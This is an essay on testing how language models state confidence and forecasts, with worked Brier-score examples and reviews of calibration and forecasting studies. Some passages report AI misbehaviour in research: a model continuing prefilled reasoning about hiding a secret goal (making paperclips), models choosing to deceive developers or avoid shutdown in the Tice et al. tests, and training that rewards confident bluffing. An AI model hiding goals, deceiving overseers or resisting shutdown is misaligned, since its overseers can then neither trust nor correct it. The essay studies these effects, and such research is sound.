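Kirk asks for the odds, so Spock should give him a rough number and its margin of error, which would be a factor of nearly 5 if he multiplied five guesses. Since Kirk can delay the raid, Spock should also mention what would improve the estimate. He could say:

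"The odds are very poor, Captain, probably worse than one in a thousand. That is a guess, and I could easily be wrong by a factor of five. We would know more after watching the sentries for an hour."

If Kirk means to go whatever the answer is, he can stop listening after "Captain".

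## Testing the percentages a language model gives

A user can ask a language model how it worked out a percentage, as Kirk could ask Spock about his odds, but the reply may be a plausible explanation with little connection to how the model produced the number. A safer test is to compare many of the model's percentages with the facts.

### Three kinds of number

Some of a model's percentages express confidence in an answer it has already given, as when it dates a treaty to 1648 and adds that it is 87% sure. Anyone can check the date in a reference book. The 87% is falsely precise if answers marked 87% are right no more often than answers marked 83%, or if rewording the question slightly would have changed the figure to 75%.

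A forecast, such as a 62% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by March, can be falsely precise in the same ways, but nobody can score it until March. The percentage also depends on the news, so its second digit means little if an ordinary day's headlines would change it by five points.

Models also give statistics without a source, such as "73.4% of small firms have no plan for a flood". Calibration doesn't apply to this figure, because it is a claim about what somebody counted. The figure is falsely precise if nobody counted, and it can be even if somebody did, because a survey of 400 firms, for example, would have a margin of error of more than four points either way.

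### A test in six steps

The same procedure works for stated confidence and for forecasts.

1. Collect several hundred of the model's answers, with the percentages it gave and the outcomes. The questions should resemble the ones people will really ask. Forecasts should concern events later than the model's training data, or it may simply be recalling what happened.
2. Count the different percentages the model used, and how often it used each.
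3. For each percentage, work out how often the model was right, or how often the event happened.
4. Compute the Brier score and compare it with the score for always stating the base rate.
5. Ask the same questions again in fresh conversations, and then in different words, to see how far the number moves.
6. Ask for the number on a different scale, such as 0 to 20, and see whether it still means the same thing.

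Repeating a question is the easiest way to detect unsupported digits, because it doesn't require knowing the outcome. Suppose a model gives forecasts of 62, 70, 55, 65 and 58% in five fresh conversations. Their mean is 62% and their standard deviation is about six points, so the second digit of any one forecast is mostly chance.

A test that rewords the question should also ask about the opposite outcome. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that puts both the Democrats and the Republicans at 60% to win the same presidential election. The two forecasts add up to more than 100%, so a tester can tell before the election that at least one is too high.

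A model can give consistent percentages that are wrong. If it writes 95% whatever the question, it will pass the fifth step, and only the third and fourth steps will reveal the problem.

### A reliability table by hand

Suppose a model has answered 200 quiz questions and gave its confidence in each answer as one of only five percentages. The last column shows the sum of the squared differences between the stated confidence and the outcome.

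| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Observed accuracy | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 68 | 85% | 12.00 |
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 10.95 |
| 90% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 7.50 |
| 80% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 6.20 |
| 50% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 2.50 |
| All | 200 | 152 | 76% | 39.15 |

In the 95% row, for example, each of the 48 right answers adds 0.05² and each of the 12 wrong ones adds 0.95², for a total of 0.12 + 10.83 = 10.95. The total for all 200 answers is 39.15, so the Brier score is 39.15/200, or 0.196. The model did worse than if it had stated 76%, its overall accuracy, every time, which would have scored 0.76 × 0.24, or 0.182.

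Its percentages still contain information, because accuracy falls steadily from the top row to the bottom. If a user replaced each stated confidence with the observed accuracy in its row, the score would improve to 0.167, which is better than the constant forecast. This slightly overstates the benefit, since the same answers are used to make the correction and to test it, so the user should check it on new ones. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each row, is 16.5 percentage points. Researchers call this the expected calibration error and would write it as 0.165.

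Two hundred answers are too few to show that the model is worse than the constant forecast. Its score is 0.013 worse, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.011. The sample is also too small to show that the model is right more often when it gives 100% than when it gives 95%. The accuracies in those two rows of the table differ by five points, with a standard error of more than six. With 800 answers in the same proportions, it would be fairly clear that the model was worse than the constant forecast, but the difference between 95% and 100% would still be uncertain.

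### Six models on a scale of 0 to 100

*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models in a similar way. It used three sets of questions: 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects; the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set; and 817 questions from TruthfulQA about common misconceptions. The models answered each question and then gave their confidence as a whole number from 0 (none) to 100 (absolute certainty). The results below are averages over the three sets.

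| Model | Commonest value | How often the model gave it | Accuracy at that value | Share of top three values | Different values used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% | 21 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% | 28 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% | 17 |
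| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% | 15 |

The scale has 101 values, but no model used more than 28 of them, and three values covered at least 78% of each model's answers. Between 89 and 97% of the numbers were multiples of five. People round too, but less often. In the Good Judgment Project, about three quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five.

Rounding does little harm, but the round numbers are too high, which is a more serious fault. Gemini gave its answer as absolutely certain on two thirds of the questions, and about a fifth of those answers were wrong. This overconfidence is closer to C-3PO's "We'll be destroyed for sure!" than to the false precision of Spock's 7,824.7. A user who sees 95 can still be misled about precision if he assumes that the model considered 93 and 96 and rejected them.

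Some of the published figures are doubtful, however. For all six models, accuracy at the most common value is exactly four points lower on GSM8K than on MMLU, and exactly four points lower again on TruthfulQA. Sampling error alone should have made those differences vary by about two points either way. GPT-5.2's overall accuracy of 78% on GSM8K also seems low for a strong model doing school mathematics.

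Another problem is Dai and Wang's report that a right answer from Gemini had a 79% chance of carrying more confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. Gemini gave a confidence of 100 to most of its right answers and most of its wrong ones, so if the accuracies are correct, that chance can't have been higher than about 62%. These problems may be mistakes in reporting. The general pattern is plausible and easy to check, but someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact figures.

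### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang then changed the range of numbers the models could use and added a seventh model, Llama-3-8B. They used a ratio to measure how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with 1 meaning that no available information was lost. The ratio averaged 0.76 on the usual scale of 0 to 100 and 0.82 on a scale of 0 to 20. It averaged 0.77 on scales of 0 to 10 and 0 to 50, and the lowest average was 0.70, on a scale of 0 to 5.

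Every model did better on the 0 to 20 scale than on the 0 to 100 scale. GPT-5.2's ratio rose only from 0.92 to 0.95, but its calibration error fell from 0.08 to 0.05. The 0 to 20 scale has steps of five percentage points, so a user loses almost nothing by trying it. The poor result for the 0 to 5 scale may come partly from the measure, which counted confidence as high only above 90% or 95%, so only a 5 qualified.

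The results for irregular ranges are harder to explain as a considered use of the scale. On a scale of 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 whole numbers are multiples of five, but GPT-5.2 gave one of them 58% of the time and Qwen3-30B 68%. Qwen3-30B also gave a number well outside the range in 21% of its answers, and GPT-5.2 in 9%. Even changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–97 slightly lowered the ratio for all six models.

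Raising the bottom of the scale caused a different error. When 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty, the models kept giving numbers near the top. On that scale 95 means 87.5%, so a model that still gives 95, as it would on a scale from 0 to 100, lowers its stated confidence only because the scale changed. GPT-5.2's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69.

For two of the models with published weights, Dai and Wang also looked at the probabilities behind each number. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, called a token, before it writes one. On the 0 to 100 scale, multiples of five made up 92% of the combined probability of the five most likely tokens for LLaMA-4-Maverick, and 94% for Qwen3-235B. On the 0 to 20 scale, the shares fell to 67% and 70%. Dai and Wang see this as a sign that the models are following how often numbers appear in their training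 text more than assessing themselves. This is limited evidence, because the models always wrote their most likely token in this experiment. The probabilities were therefore bound to match the written numbers, and the match doesn't show where the preference for those numbers came from.

GPT-5.2 still gave multiples of five 88% of the time on MMLU when the researchers sampled its tokens more randomly. Telling it to act as a calibrated forecaster barely changed its ratio.

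Heavy rounding also makes the calibration error unreliable, because researchers usually calculate it by sorting the percentages into wide groups. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, Dai and Wang got a calibration error of 0.082 with ten groups of equal width, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten groups containing equal numbers of answers. If a model uses only 20 or so values, a table with one row for each value, like the one for the 200 quiz answers, can replace the groups and avoid the problem, although the rarely used values will have very few answers.

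### Forecasts without any news

Quiz questions test whether a model can judge what it knows, while forecasting also tests whether it knows anything useful about the event. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The models were given only the question, with no news or market price. The main results cover the half of the questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025.

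| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.210 |
| Always the base rate | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.234 |

The Claude models beat the base rate by 11 to 15%. Qwen2.5-32B was not clearly better than it, and the smaller Qwen model did worse than the base rate.

Li and colleagues also split the Brier score for Claude Opus into Murphy's three parts. Reliability was 0.012, resolution 0.034 and uncertainty 0.215. Perfect calibration would therefore have improved the score by only 0.012. Nearly all the remaining error came from the model's failure to separate likely events from unlikely ones, which is unsurprising because it had no access to news.

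Newer versions were no better. Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions, a small but statistically significant difference. Sonnet 4.6 did no better than Sonnet 4.5, even though nearly 500 of the outcomes could have been in its training data. Li and colleagues treat the later questions as falling after the training data of all four Claude models, but by their own dates Sonnet 4.6's data ran to January 2026. About 350 of Sonnet 4.6's answers are missing because the researchers' software couldn't read them. Li and colleagues don't compare the models with Polymarket's own prices, which would have been a much harder standard than the base rate.

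Asking several models for a second opinion helps less than it might seem. On the later questions, the correlation between two Claude models' squared errors averaged 0.75. If four of them all give 30%, they are probably making much the same mistakes.

### Training a model on its forecasting record

Developers can use the scores to improve a model as well as judge it. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about news events whose outcomes were already known. The model saw summaries of articles published before a cutoff date and made eight forecasts for each question. Training then made the model more likely to use the kind of reasoning behind its better-scoring forecasts.

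The team trained five versions, each with a different scoring rule, and tested them on 965 new questions. All five rules are strictly proper, so in theory they all reward the same honest forecast. The spherical rule, like Brier's, is a general-purpose score. Of the two beta rules, Beta(2,8) gives extra weight to errors at low probabilities and Beta(8,8) to errors around 50%.

| Scoring rule used in training | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
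|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 |

The model trained with the Brier score had the best Brier score, 0.1648, and the model trained with the logarithmic score had the lowest calibration error. Of the test events, 28.5% happened, so a constant forecast of 28.5% would have had a Brier score of about 0.204. The original model beat that by 0.018 and the model trained with the Brier score beat it by 0.039, so training roughly doubled the advantage over the base rate.

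The choice between the two leading rules seems to matter less. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times with each rule, the versions trained with the logarithmic score had a slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. Their calibration error varied from 0.031 to 0.063 between runs, so 0.043 isn't a fixed property of the method.

The trained models also made many more low-probability forecasts than the original model did, which suits questions that mostly resolve "no". That could be an improvement in judgement, but it might work less well on sets of questions where half the events happen.

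The same study gives a rough idea of how much a model's forecast changes when someone repeats the question. The original model's Brier score was 0.1861 with each of its five forecasts per question scored separately, and 0.1788 with only their median scored. If the median behaves much like an average, that improvement means repeated forecasts on one question typically differed from their average by nearly ten percentage points. For the version trained with the Brier score, the same calculation gives about seven points. A single "62%" from either model could easily have been 55% or 70%, so at most its first digit is meaningful. Taking the median of five forecasts improved the original model's score about a third as much as training did.

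Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, a company that builds forecasting models, and the questions came from the company's software. The other two are academics, one of them Philip Tetlock. The tests used held-out questions with known outcomes, which makes the improvement believable. However, they cover only one model and one way of making questions.

### The strongest forecasting systems in late 2026

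The best systems search for recent news, break the question into parts and combine forecasts from several models. ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares such systems with superforecasters. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. The institute expected models to match superforecasters around late 2026.

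The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) ranks a system from Cassi AI first and finds that entries from xAI and Google DeepMind are also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For Cassi, the p-value for a difference was 0.41, so the data are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest lead for either side.

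The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from the models, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving models with a human record that has not been updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

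The market price is a harder test. On some questions, ForecastBench gives entrants the current price from a prediction market. In a pseudonymous analysis, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) counted 527 forecasters on the site by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price they had received, so they would have done better by copying it. None clearly beat the price after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because about 26 of 527 forecasters with no advantage would pass an ordinary 5% test by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. An entrant can therefore score well on these questions by staying near the market price, without adding much of its own.

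Metaculus, a forecasting site, compares humans and machines on the same questions. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots trailed a team of ten professionals by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08 points, so the result depends heavily on which bots are in the team.

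An AI won the Metaculus Cup, the site's open competition, for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Most people don't use these specialised systems. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models like ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them, and says that researchers still need to learn how well the systems' success carries over to less traditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A percentage from a chatbot that hasn't looked at the news is probably closer to the forecasts that Li and colleagues tested. None of these competitions has nearly enough questions to show that a forecast of 62% is better than one of 60%.

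### Statistics without a source

A statistic in a model's prose needs a different test, because there is no outcome to wait for. A tester could collect 100 unsourced figures from the model's ordinary answers and try to trace each one. Some will match a source, some will differ from the source they seem to come from, and some will be untraceable. Failure to find a source doesn't prove that the model invented the figure, but a model that produces many untraceable figures is a poor guide to facts. If 20 of the 100 are untraceable, the share among all the model's unsourced figures is probably between about 12% and 28%.

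The tester has to open the sources a model cites, because a model that invents a statistic can also invent a reference for it, or cite a real report that doesn't contain the number. The tester should also check what the source counted, since a model can easily turn a correct percentage for large firms in one country into a claim about all firms.

If five fresh conversations give 73.4%, 68% and three other figures in answer to the same question, the model is probably not recalling a source. Agreement is only weak evidence that the figure is correct, because the model could repeat a published mistake every time, such as Nerdist's misquotation of R2-D2's odds.

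The tester can ask for a range when nobody knows a quantity exactly. If a model's 90% ranges are well calibrated, about 45 out of 50 will contain the true value. A well-calibrated model would get 40 or fewer only about one time in 40, so that result would be good evidence that the ranges are too narrow.

A model could make its ranges contain the true value by giving absurdly wide ones, so the score has to include their width. Gneiting and Raftery describe a suitable rule, in which the penalty for a 90% range is its width, plus 20 times its distance from the true value if it misses. The 2022 census put Paraguay's population at 6.11 million. Measured in millions, a range of 6.9 to 7.1 million gets a penalty of 0.2 for its width and 15.8 for the miss, a total of 16. A range of 6 to 7 million gets a penalty of 1.

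## Whether fictional machines explain how models quote numbers

People may compare a chatbot to Spock when it says it is 95% sure and turns out to be wrong. The comparison could mean only that models and fictional machines quote numbers in similar ways, which anyone can check by comparing examples of each. It could also mean that models do this because their training text contains scenes like Spock's, but that causal claim is much harder to test.

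Spock and C-3PO quote more digits than they can justify, while the models that Dai and Wang tested mostly gave round numbers. Both the characters and the models are too sure of their numbers and seldom explain where the numbers come from. An unsourced statistic such as "73.4% of small firms" looks more like Spock's odds, but even more like a sentence from a survey report.

Even if language models quoted numbers exactly as fictional machines do, that wouldn't show that the habit came from fiction. Screenwriters presumably had Spock quote decimals because audiences already associated them with scientists and computers. The decimals in Spock's lines and in a model's answers could therefore both come from the way technical people write.

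### Five explanations and their predictions

Language models could plausibly be imitating fictional machines when they quote exact odds. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from sources such as books and websites, which requires learning how different kinds of speakers talk. Developers then use post-training to make it answer as a helpful AI assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that this assistant is a character built from characters in the pretraining text, including fictional AIs. In one example, they wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which mentioned hiding a secret goal, and the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips. This is a stock goal in stories about AI takeover, and they consider it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged it. If the model picked up this goal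 from fiction, it might also have picked up the habit of quoting exact odds there.

Models may instead be copying ordinary people. An early test, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), found that four models gave their confidence only in multiples of five, mostly between 80 and 100%, and suggested that they were imitating human expressions. Reports and journalism are another possible source. They contain many decimals, which usually come from actual counts, but a language model can learn to write similar sentences without having the data.

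The prompt alone may explain much of how models quote numbers. Researchers often tell a model to answer with only a number, which rules out answers like "fairly sure".

Finally, training may reward confident answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students in an exam that gives no marks for a blank. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore one that admits doubt. They add that overconfident bluffs are often specific too, such as "September 30" where "sometime in autumn" would be honest. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to the people who rate models' answers during training, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so the model learns to produce them.

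| Explanation | Digits | Confidence | If nobody asks for a number | If the model plays a robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional machines | Decimals and long odds | Extreme | Sometimes quotes odds anyway | Stronger effect |
| Human habit | Multiples of five | Much like people's | Mostly uses words | No special effect |
| Reports and journalism | Decimals in statistics | No prediction | Statistics in factual prose | No special effect |
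| Prompts that demand a number | Whatever the prompt specifies | No prediction | No number | No special effect |
| Rewards for confident answers | No prediction for percentages | Too high | Firm, specific answers | No special effect |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. A model's "95%" might be a number because the prompt required one, round because people round their estimates, and too high because of the model's training.

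### What the numbers show so far

The preference for round numbers fits human habit best. It is weaker evidence against the influence of fiction than it seems, because Dai and Wang told their models to give whole numbers, which ruled out answers like 94.7. But the models also rarely gave whole numbers like 93 or 87, which a model that had learned from Spock to give exact figures should have used more often.

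How researchers ask also affects how high the numbers are. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave GPT-4o science questions at school, college and expert level. When it answered each question and rated its confidence, its calibration error averaged 23 percentage points. When they asked only how many of ten questions it could answer, and collected the answers separately, the error fell to 13. (These are averages of the nine results printed for GPT-4o. The paper's own averages for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet appear to be swapped.) It isn't obvious how imitating a character would explain that drop.

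Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) provide some direct evidence about training text in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*. They studied models whose training data is public. For each quiz question, they retrieved ten training examples that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the model's reply. They estimated which examples had more influence on the stated confidence by checking whether learning from an example would push the model in the same direction as learning from the exchange.

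The examples about the subject won only about 44% of these comparisons for OLMo2-13B and about 59% for the smaller OLMo2-7B. The larger model's confidence therefore seems to come more from text that talks about confidence than from text about the subject, and Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. Their method gives estimates, which can be a poor guide to what would happen if someone retrained the model without the examples. It would also probably miss C-3PO's line about the asteroid field, which shares hardly any words with a request for the probability that an answer is correct.

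Either fiction or rewards could explain overconfidence in models, since C-3PO is also very sure of his predictions of disaster. The two explanations differ on when the overconfidence should appear. Pretraining includes the fiction, so overconfidence learned from it should be present by the end of that stage. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and worse calibrated after reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards some answers over others. This favours the explanation based on rewards, but the charts use the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to the options A to D in multiple-choice questions, and a percentage that a model writes in a sentence could still have another source.

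### Rewards and stated confidence

The exam analogy explains why models guess, but it doesn't by itself explain why they write high percentages. If a grader checks only whether the answer is right, a model gets the same mark whether it adds "95% sure" or "55% sure". The high percentages could come from the raters' preference for confident answers, or the habit of answering firmly might carry over to the number.

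Kalai and colleagues propose changing the exam. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the threshold. A model with a chance *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.)

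Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on this idea. They first put a random threshold in each prompt, but the model did not adjust how often it declined to answer. They then had it state its confidence, *p*, and averaged a rescaled version of the reward over every possible threshold. If all thresholds are equally common, a right answer earns 2*p* − *p*² and a wrong one loses *p*². This is the Brier score again, with a bonus for being right, so the model does best on average by stating its true chance of being right. A wrong answer loses 0.90 if the model said 95%, and 0.30 if it said 55%.

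The model was trained on mathematics problems, but its calibration carried over to a test of general knowledge. Its calibration error there was similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. This result and the forecasting experiments by Turtel and colleagues are good evidence that rewards can change a model's stated confidence while the fiction in its pretraining text stays the same. They don't prove that rewards caused the overconfidence in the first place, because changing the rewards could reduce it whatever its cause.

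### How text about AI changes a model

Text about AI can affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built small language models that differed mainly in what their training text said about AI. They then asked each model to choose between a good action and a bad one in situations where an AI could, for example, deceive its developers or avoid being shut down.

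| Training text | Bad action chosen |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| The same, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% on badly behaved AIs | 51% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% on well-behaved AIs | 9% |

Most of the benefit of the good examples remained after post-training. When Tice and colleagues also instructed the post-trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples.

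The result supports the fictional explanation less than it first appears to. Bad examples had a small effect overall and none on questions from sources that the extra documents didn't cover. Tice and colleagues also tried adding stories, including public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give the characters a kind AI companion. The stories worked much less well than the main set of documents, most of which read like short articles. The comparison wasn't fair, because the article-like documents closely matched the test questions and the stories didn't, and because the main set also included some science fiction. Tice and colleagues suggest that the stories also worked less well because many of the words in a story are about plot and scenery.

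The effects were also narrow. Measures of broad personality traits, such as extraversion, barely changed. Training a model on stories about treacherous computers therefore probably won't make it quote odds as a side effect. Any such influence from fiction would have to come from scenes in which machines quote odds, and those must make up far less than 1% of any training text.

None of the main tests asked a model how sure it was. The examples in the essay by Marks and colleagues are mostly about goals, emotions and the way models describe themselves. They do cite research which found that, among the characters a model can represent, the assistant is most similar to helpful, professional humans. Other research they cite found that representations of chatbots such as Alexa are often active too. Such an assistant might learn how to quote numbers from consultants as easily as from fictional robots.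 Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same idea, adds that models may become less like characters as post-training grows longer and more intensive, which it did in 2025.

### Evidence from role-play

If models copy how characters quote numbers, changing the character should change the numbers. The evidence is mixed. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* told a model that it was "a confident GPT" or "a cautious GPT", and its stated confidence hardly changed. But Xu and colleagues found that three models gave higher confidence when answering as an expert and lower confidence when answering as a layman, though their accuracy was about the same in both roles. Telling a model what sort of person it is may work better than telling it how confident to be, but the experiments used different models and questions, so the reason for the different results isn't clear.

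Neither experiment used a robot. The study people are most likely to remember on this subject involved *Star Trek*, but it tested arithmetic. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) let models write their own instructions for solving school mathematics problems. On a set of 50 questions, the instructions that scored best for Llama2-70B told it to plot a course through turbulence and find the source of an anomaly, and started its answer with "Captain's Log". Battle and Gollapudi took this as a sign that an affinity for *Star Trek* could improve a model's mathematics.

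Their own figures hardly support that. With the *Star Trek* instructions, the model solved 33 of the 50 problems used to choose those instructions, but only 26 of 50 other problems. Without such instructions, it solved 30 of the other 50. That four-problem gap is too small to show that the theme did harm, but it gives no evidence that the theme helped.

Nobody seems to have followed up the *Star Trek* result directly, but later research on roles has made it look less surprising. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that expert roles usually improve performance or make no significant difference, while irrelevant details about the character can lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found that expert roles change a model's style more reliably than its ability, and encourage longer answers and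 more cautious language. A theme can therefore make a difference for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

### Experiments that would decide it

No published experiment appears to test whether fiction causes models to quote numbers as they do, though a small one could easily have escaped notice. A role-play test would be easy to run. A researcher could ask a model the same 1,000 questions, first with no role and then as Spock, C-3PO, an unnamed robot and a weather forecaster. The test would also need a character as distinctive as Spock who isn't known for quoting odds, such as the ship's doctor, in case any vivid role changes the answers. Each role would need several wordings, in case the wording changes them too.

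She would ask every question twice, in separate conversations. One version would add "How sure are you?" without specifying the form of the answer. The other wouldn't mention confidence, so that she could count how often the model gave a number anyway.

Digits and calibration need separate scores, because playing Spock might add decimals without making the model more overconfident. To measure digits, she could count the decimals, the odds and the percentages that aren't multiples of five. A thousand questions per role would be enough to detect a rise in the share of such percentages from 10% to 15%. To measure calibration, she could round every percentage to the nearest five before computing the Brier score, so that extra digits couldn't affect the result.

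If the model quotes decimals when playing Spock, that shows only that it can imitate Spock. The unnamed robot role is more informative, because quoting more decimals in that role than as the weather forecaster would show that the model associates machines in general with exact figures. If the model also behaves more like the robot than the forecaster when it has no role, the fictional explanation becomes more likely, though the association could still come from technical writing about real machines.

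Only a training experiment can settle that. Tice and colleagues found that documents added in the last 1% of pretraining had a large effect, so a researcher could start from a nearly finished model instead of paying for a new one. She would make four copies and give each a different set of extra scenes:

- machines quoting exact odds without a source, as in the films
- the same scenes with human speakers
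- machines that name their evidence and give a range
- machines in similar danger who don't mention odds

All four would then get the same post-training and the same questions, none of which would mention robots. The assistant would be copying fictional AIs if only the scenes with machine speakers made it quote unsourced odds, and copying whatever it reads if the scenes with human speakers had the same effect. Each version would need several training runs, because two runs on identical text can differ by chance. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat theirs.

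The copies would see far more of these scenes than any ordinary model does. If that made no difference, the fictional explanation would be much less plausible. If it did, someone would still have to train a model from scratch without the scenes to find out whether the usual number of them matters. Removing them would take a lot of work, because the lines also appear in reviews, jokes and lists of clichés. Descriptions may teach as much as scenes do. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

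The same experiment could also test the effect of rewards. The researcher could post-train two versions of each copy, one with a reward that depends only on whether the answer is right and one with a reward that also scores the stated confidence. They could then compare how much the scenes and the rewards each change the model's numbers.

### What the scenes would teach

A model that did learn from C-3PO would learn to give a number without saying where it came from, and not to correct itself. By *The Last Jedi*, the droid has seen his friends beat long odds twice, and the next odds he quotes are longer still. A model also learns what usually comes next in a text, and in these films long odds come shortly before an escape, so it might learn to quote terrible odds and then predict success.

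A rewritten C-3PO could say that 3 of the 40 ships recorded entering a field like this one made it through, so the Falcon's chance is probably between 3 and 20%. After the escape, he would change the record to 4 out of 41. He might add that he has now given eight crews about one chance in ten, that five of them have survived, and that his estimates are clearly too low.

Such scenes could backfire, because a model might copy the sentence about 40 ships without having any records, and inventing a source is worse than giving none. Some scenes should therefore show a droid who has no data, considers giving a figure, and explains why he won't. Tice and colleagues note that their good examples often showed an AI considering the wrong choice before rejecting it, and they think this may be why adding good examples worked better than only removing bad ones.

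The endings matter too. If every crew survives, a model will learn that the droid's odds don't predict survival, however carefully the droid explains them. To avoid this, the writer would have to decide who lives by drawing lots at the stated odds, so that nine in ten crews given a 10% chance of survival die.
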